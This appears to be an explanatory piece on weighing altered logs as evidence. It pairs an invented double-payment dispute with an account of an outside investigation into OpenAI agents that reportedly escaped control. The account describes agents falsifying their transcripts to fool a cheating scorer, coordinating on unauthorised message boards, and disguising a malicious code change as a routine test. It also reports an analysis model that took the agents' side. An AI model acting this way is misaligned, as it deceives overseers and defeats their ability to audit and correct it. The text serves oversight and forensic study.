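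Agents had a strong motive to falsify their transcripts, because many wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read them to check for cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found at least one action whose recorded command or result was false. All the cases they found were small experiments.

Who gains from a correction in the invented log depends on the dispute. Entry 13 records two payments and one approval, which embarrasses the company in front of its auditors but helps it get its money back from the supplier. Entry 11 helps the engineers who run P and hurts those who run Q, and Lind works with neither group. Most honest corrections help somebody, so the fact that someone gains is only a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

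### Signs of a dishonest amendment

Some patterns should make an investigator suspicious, but each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | Dishonest explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments cluster after a complaint | The company rewrote the log once it knew the accusation | The complaint was the first reason anyone had to check | See whether the evidence cited is older than the complaint and held by an outsider |
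| Many amendments give identical reasons | Someone invented a pretext and pasted it | One fault affected many entries | Look for entries that the same fault must have affected but nobody amended |
| All corrections favour one side | The company left the errors that help it | One fault moved every value the same way | Search for errors in the other direction, and ask which proposals the approver refused |
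| A file's own times disagree with the times in its entries | Someone backdated the amendments | Copying a file or restoring a backup gave it a new time, or the time zones differ | Compare both with an outside checkpoint |

The invented log shows three of these signs, although Lind was honest. She wrote her amendments after an automatic check reported a violation, entry 12 gives a single reason for four changes, and all four changes move times in the company's favor.

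Corrections that all point one way are surprising only if they are independent. If honest errors are as likely to hurt the company as to help it, ten independent corrections will all help it about once in a thousand cases. Ten corrections for the same fast clock should all point the same way, because they fix a single error.

The most revealing test here is to look at the entries nobody amended. If machine B's clock was 412 seconds fast, the timestamps on the 3,000 other entries it wrote that day are wrong too. If the company corrected only the four entries that clear the company, Okafor should ask why. He should also check whether the same correction would make some other payment that day look worse.

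### Grading each claim separately

Okafor can write down each claim that matters and ask what would still support it if he disregarded everything the company could have altered. This is better than rejecting the whole log, as the supplier would like, or accepting all of it, as the company would like.

| Claim | Outside evidence | What depends on the company | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company paid twice | The bank's two debits and the payment service's two requests | Nothing important | Proved without the log |
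| The approver approved only one payment | None | Entry 6, machine B's file, the approval system's records and the approver's own testimony | Moderate |
| She approved it before the first payment | The bank's time for the payment, and the model provider's time for one of Q's requests, which confirms the clock error | The time of the approval itself, which only machine B recorded | Strong, if machine B's file is genuine |
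| Q, not P, checked the bank account | The model provider's copy of Q's request | The matching tool-call number in entry 5, and machine B's list of running programs | Strong |
| What P did in the missing ninety seconds | Three status queries at the payment service and one request at the model provider | Whether P or the code around it sent the queries | Four events known, the rest unknown |

Lind put most of her effort into the clock, and the order of approval and payment is now well supported. But the lawsuit depends on how many payments the approver accepted, and all the evidence for that comes from the company or its employee, so Okafor should spend his time on that question. He could ask who had access to the approval system, look for traces of a deleted approval in its backups, and suggest questions for the approver's deposition.

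Suppose he discovers that an engineer did alter entry 6 on the evening of 14 September. He would then have good reason to reject the whole log, because anyone who could falsify one entry could probably falsify the others. He could no longer accept claims that rest on the company's records alone, so the number of approvals would be unknown. The order of approval and payment would also be doubtful. But the bank's two debits and the provider's copy of Q's request would be as reliable as before.

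Wijk and colleagues treated the falsified transcripts in a similar way. They worked out that the agents' technique could make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, but could not remove anything already recorded. The agent's preparations for using the technique also remained visible. They could therefore keep using these transcripts while treating later commands and results with more caution, though they couldn't rule out more sophisticated tampering that left no trace.

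### Three investigators and six days

Investigators can assess only the evidence they receive. The three-person team from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

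| Visit | Records available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first and 200 more later; the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full copy of the board | A map of the kinds of messages, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | A further, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some had falsified recorded actions |

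OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators ran the tracing test on this set and found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a broader set, selected with a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the board.

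The late records changed the investigators' account of events. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what happened and of the agents' goals "shifted greatly" during the last visit. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Even a careful and honest report written after the first visit could have missed one of the main organisers.

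Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too many for the team to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol is an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nobody could question the unreleased model that powered the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Sol missed a large amount of data for one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

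Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. They checked samples by hand, which was difficult because the messages made little sense without their context. Without Sol, they could not have done the work in six days. In future, investigators could have an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis. If confidentiality is the obstacle, they could run an openly available model on the company's own machines. An unrelated model will also make mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones, so investigators could read the parts of the log on which the two models disagree.

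### The case for access on the company's terms

OpenAI didn't have to give outsiders access, and the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that no rule required it to make this level of detail public. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They credit the company with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and letting them question its researchers while its own investigation was still under way. An investigator with legal powers might have obtained more, but none had produced an account by the time Wijk and colleagues published theirs, about six weeks after the attack.

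Jackson and Ford also give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders, but they object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. An earlier letter from his office had complained that OpenAI had not yet released the relevant logs.

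The investigators knew that a report that was hard on OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a court-appointed expert would feel less of this pressure.

A review with a limited scope can leave out a lot. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see and whether it had given them data about that website. METR and Redwood's report had warned that agents also communicated elsewhere and that the wider pattern was out of scope. But a reader who remembered only the headline figure of 70,000 messages and files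 could easily have taken it for the total.

The criticism is stronger against the arrangement than against the findings. The account of what happened on the main board from 8 to 13 July is based on a nearly complete set of records and a test of its completeness. But the investigation couldn't establish how often OpenAI's agents behave this way, because OpenAI had excluded that question. Access on a company's terms is therefore a good way to get a first account quickly, but further investigation is still needed.

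The next step is to compare the corrected log with other parties' records. According to TechSpot, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, and OpenAI can't edit that record. OpenAI reports that it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood's remit did not include checking OpenAI's account. The Decoder reported that METR would also want to search a model's training data for similar incidents to learn how such behaviour arises.

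Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI faced a Senate investigation. At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Disclosing the gaps

Wijk and colleagues set a good example by describing the limits of their evidence. They state who chose the dates and give OpenAI's reason for the starting date, which they could not check. They explain how OpenAI selected each set of transcripts, and they mark findings from the early visits that they didn't repeat on the full data. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they also paraphrased it, using curly brackets so that readers wouldn't mistake the paraphrases for quotations.

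The purchasing company could attach a similar statement to its log.

| Question | Answer for the invented log |
|---|---|
| What does the log cover? | One run by P and Q on 14 September, from 09:12:58 to 09:15:46 |
| Who chose this range? | The company |
| What is missing? | Any entries between 09:14:09 and 09:15:39, and two fields of entry 2 |
| How did the company test whether the log is complete? | Lind compared it with the files on machines A and B and with the bank's, payment service's and model provider's records |
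| Who could have changed it before the first checkpoint? | Four engineers, until the morning of 15 September |
| Who analysed it? | Lind, an employee from outside the purchasing team |
| When did the evidence arrive? | The local files on 15 September, and the model provider's export some days later |

Okafor should first question the range, which the company chose. It looks natural because it covers the whole run, but if P had also paid another supplier twice in August, a log that begins on 14 September would make the double payment look like a single accident.
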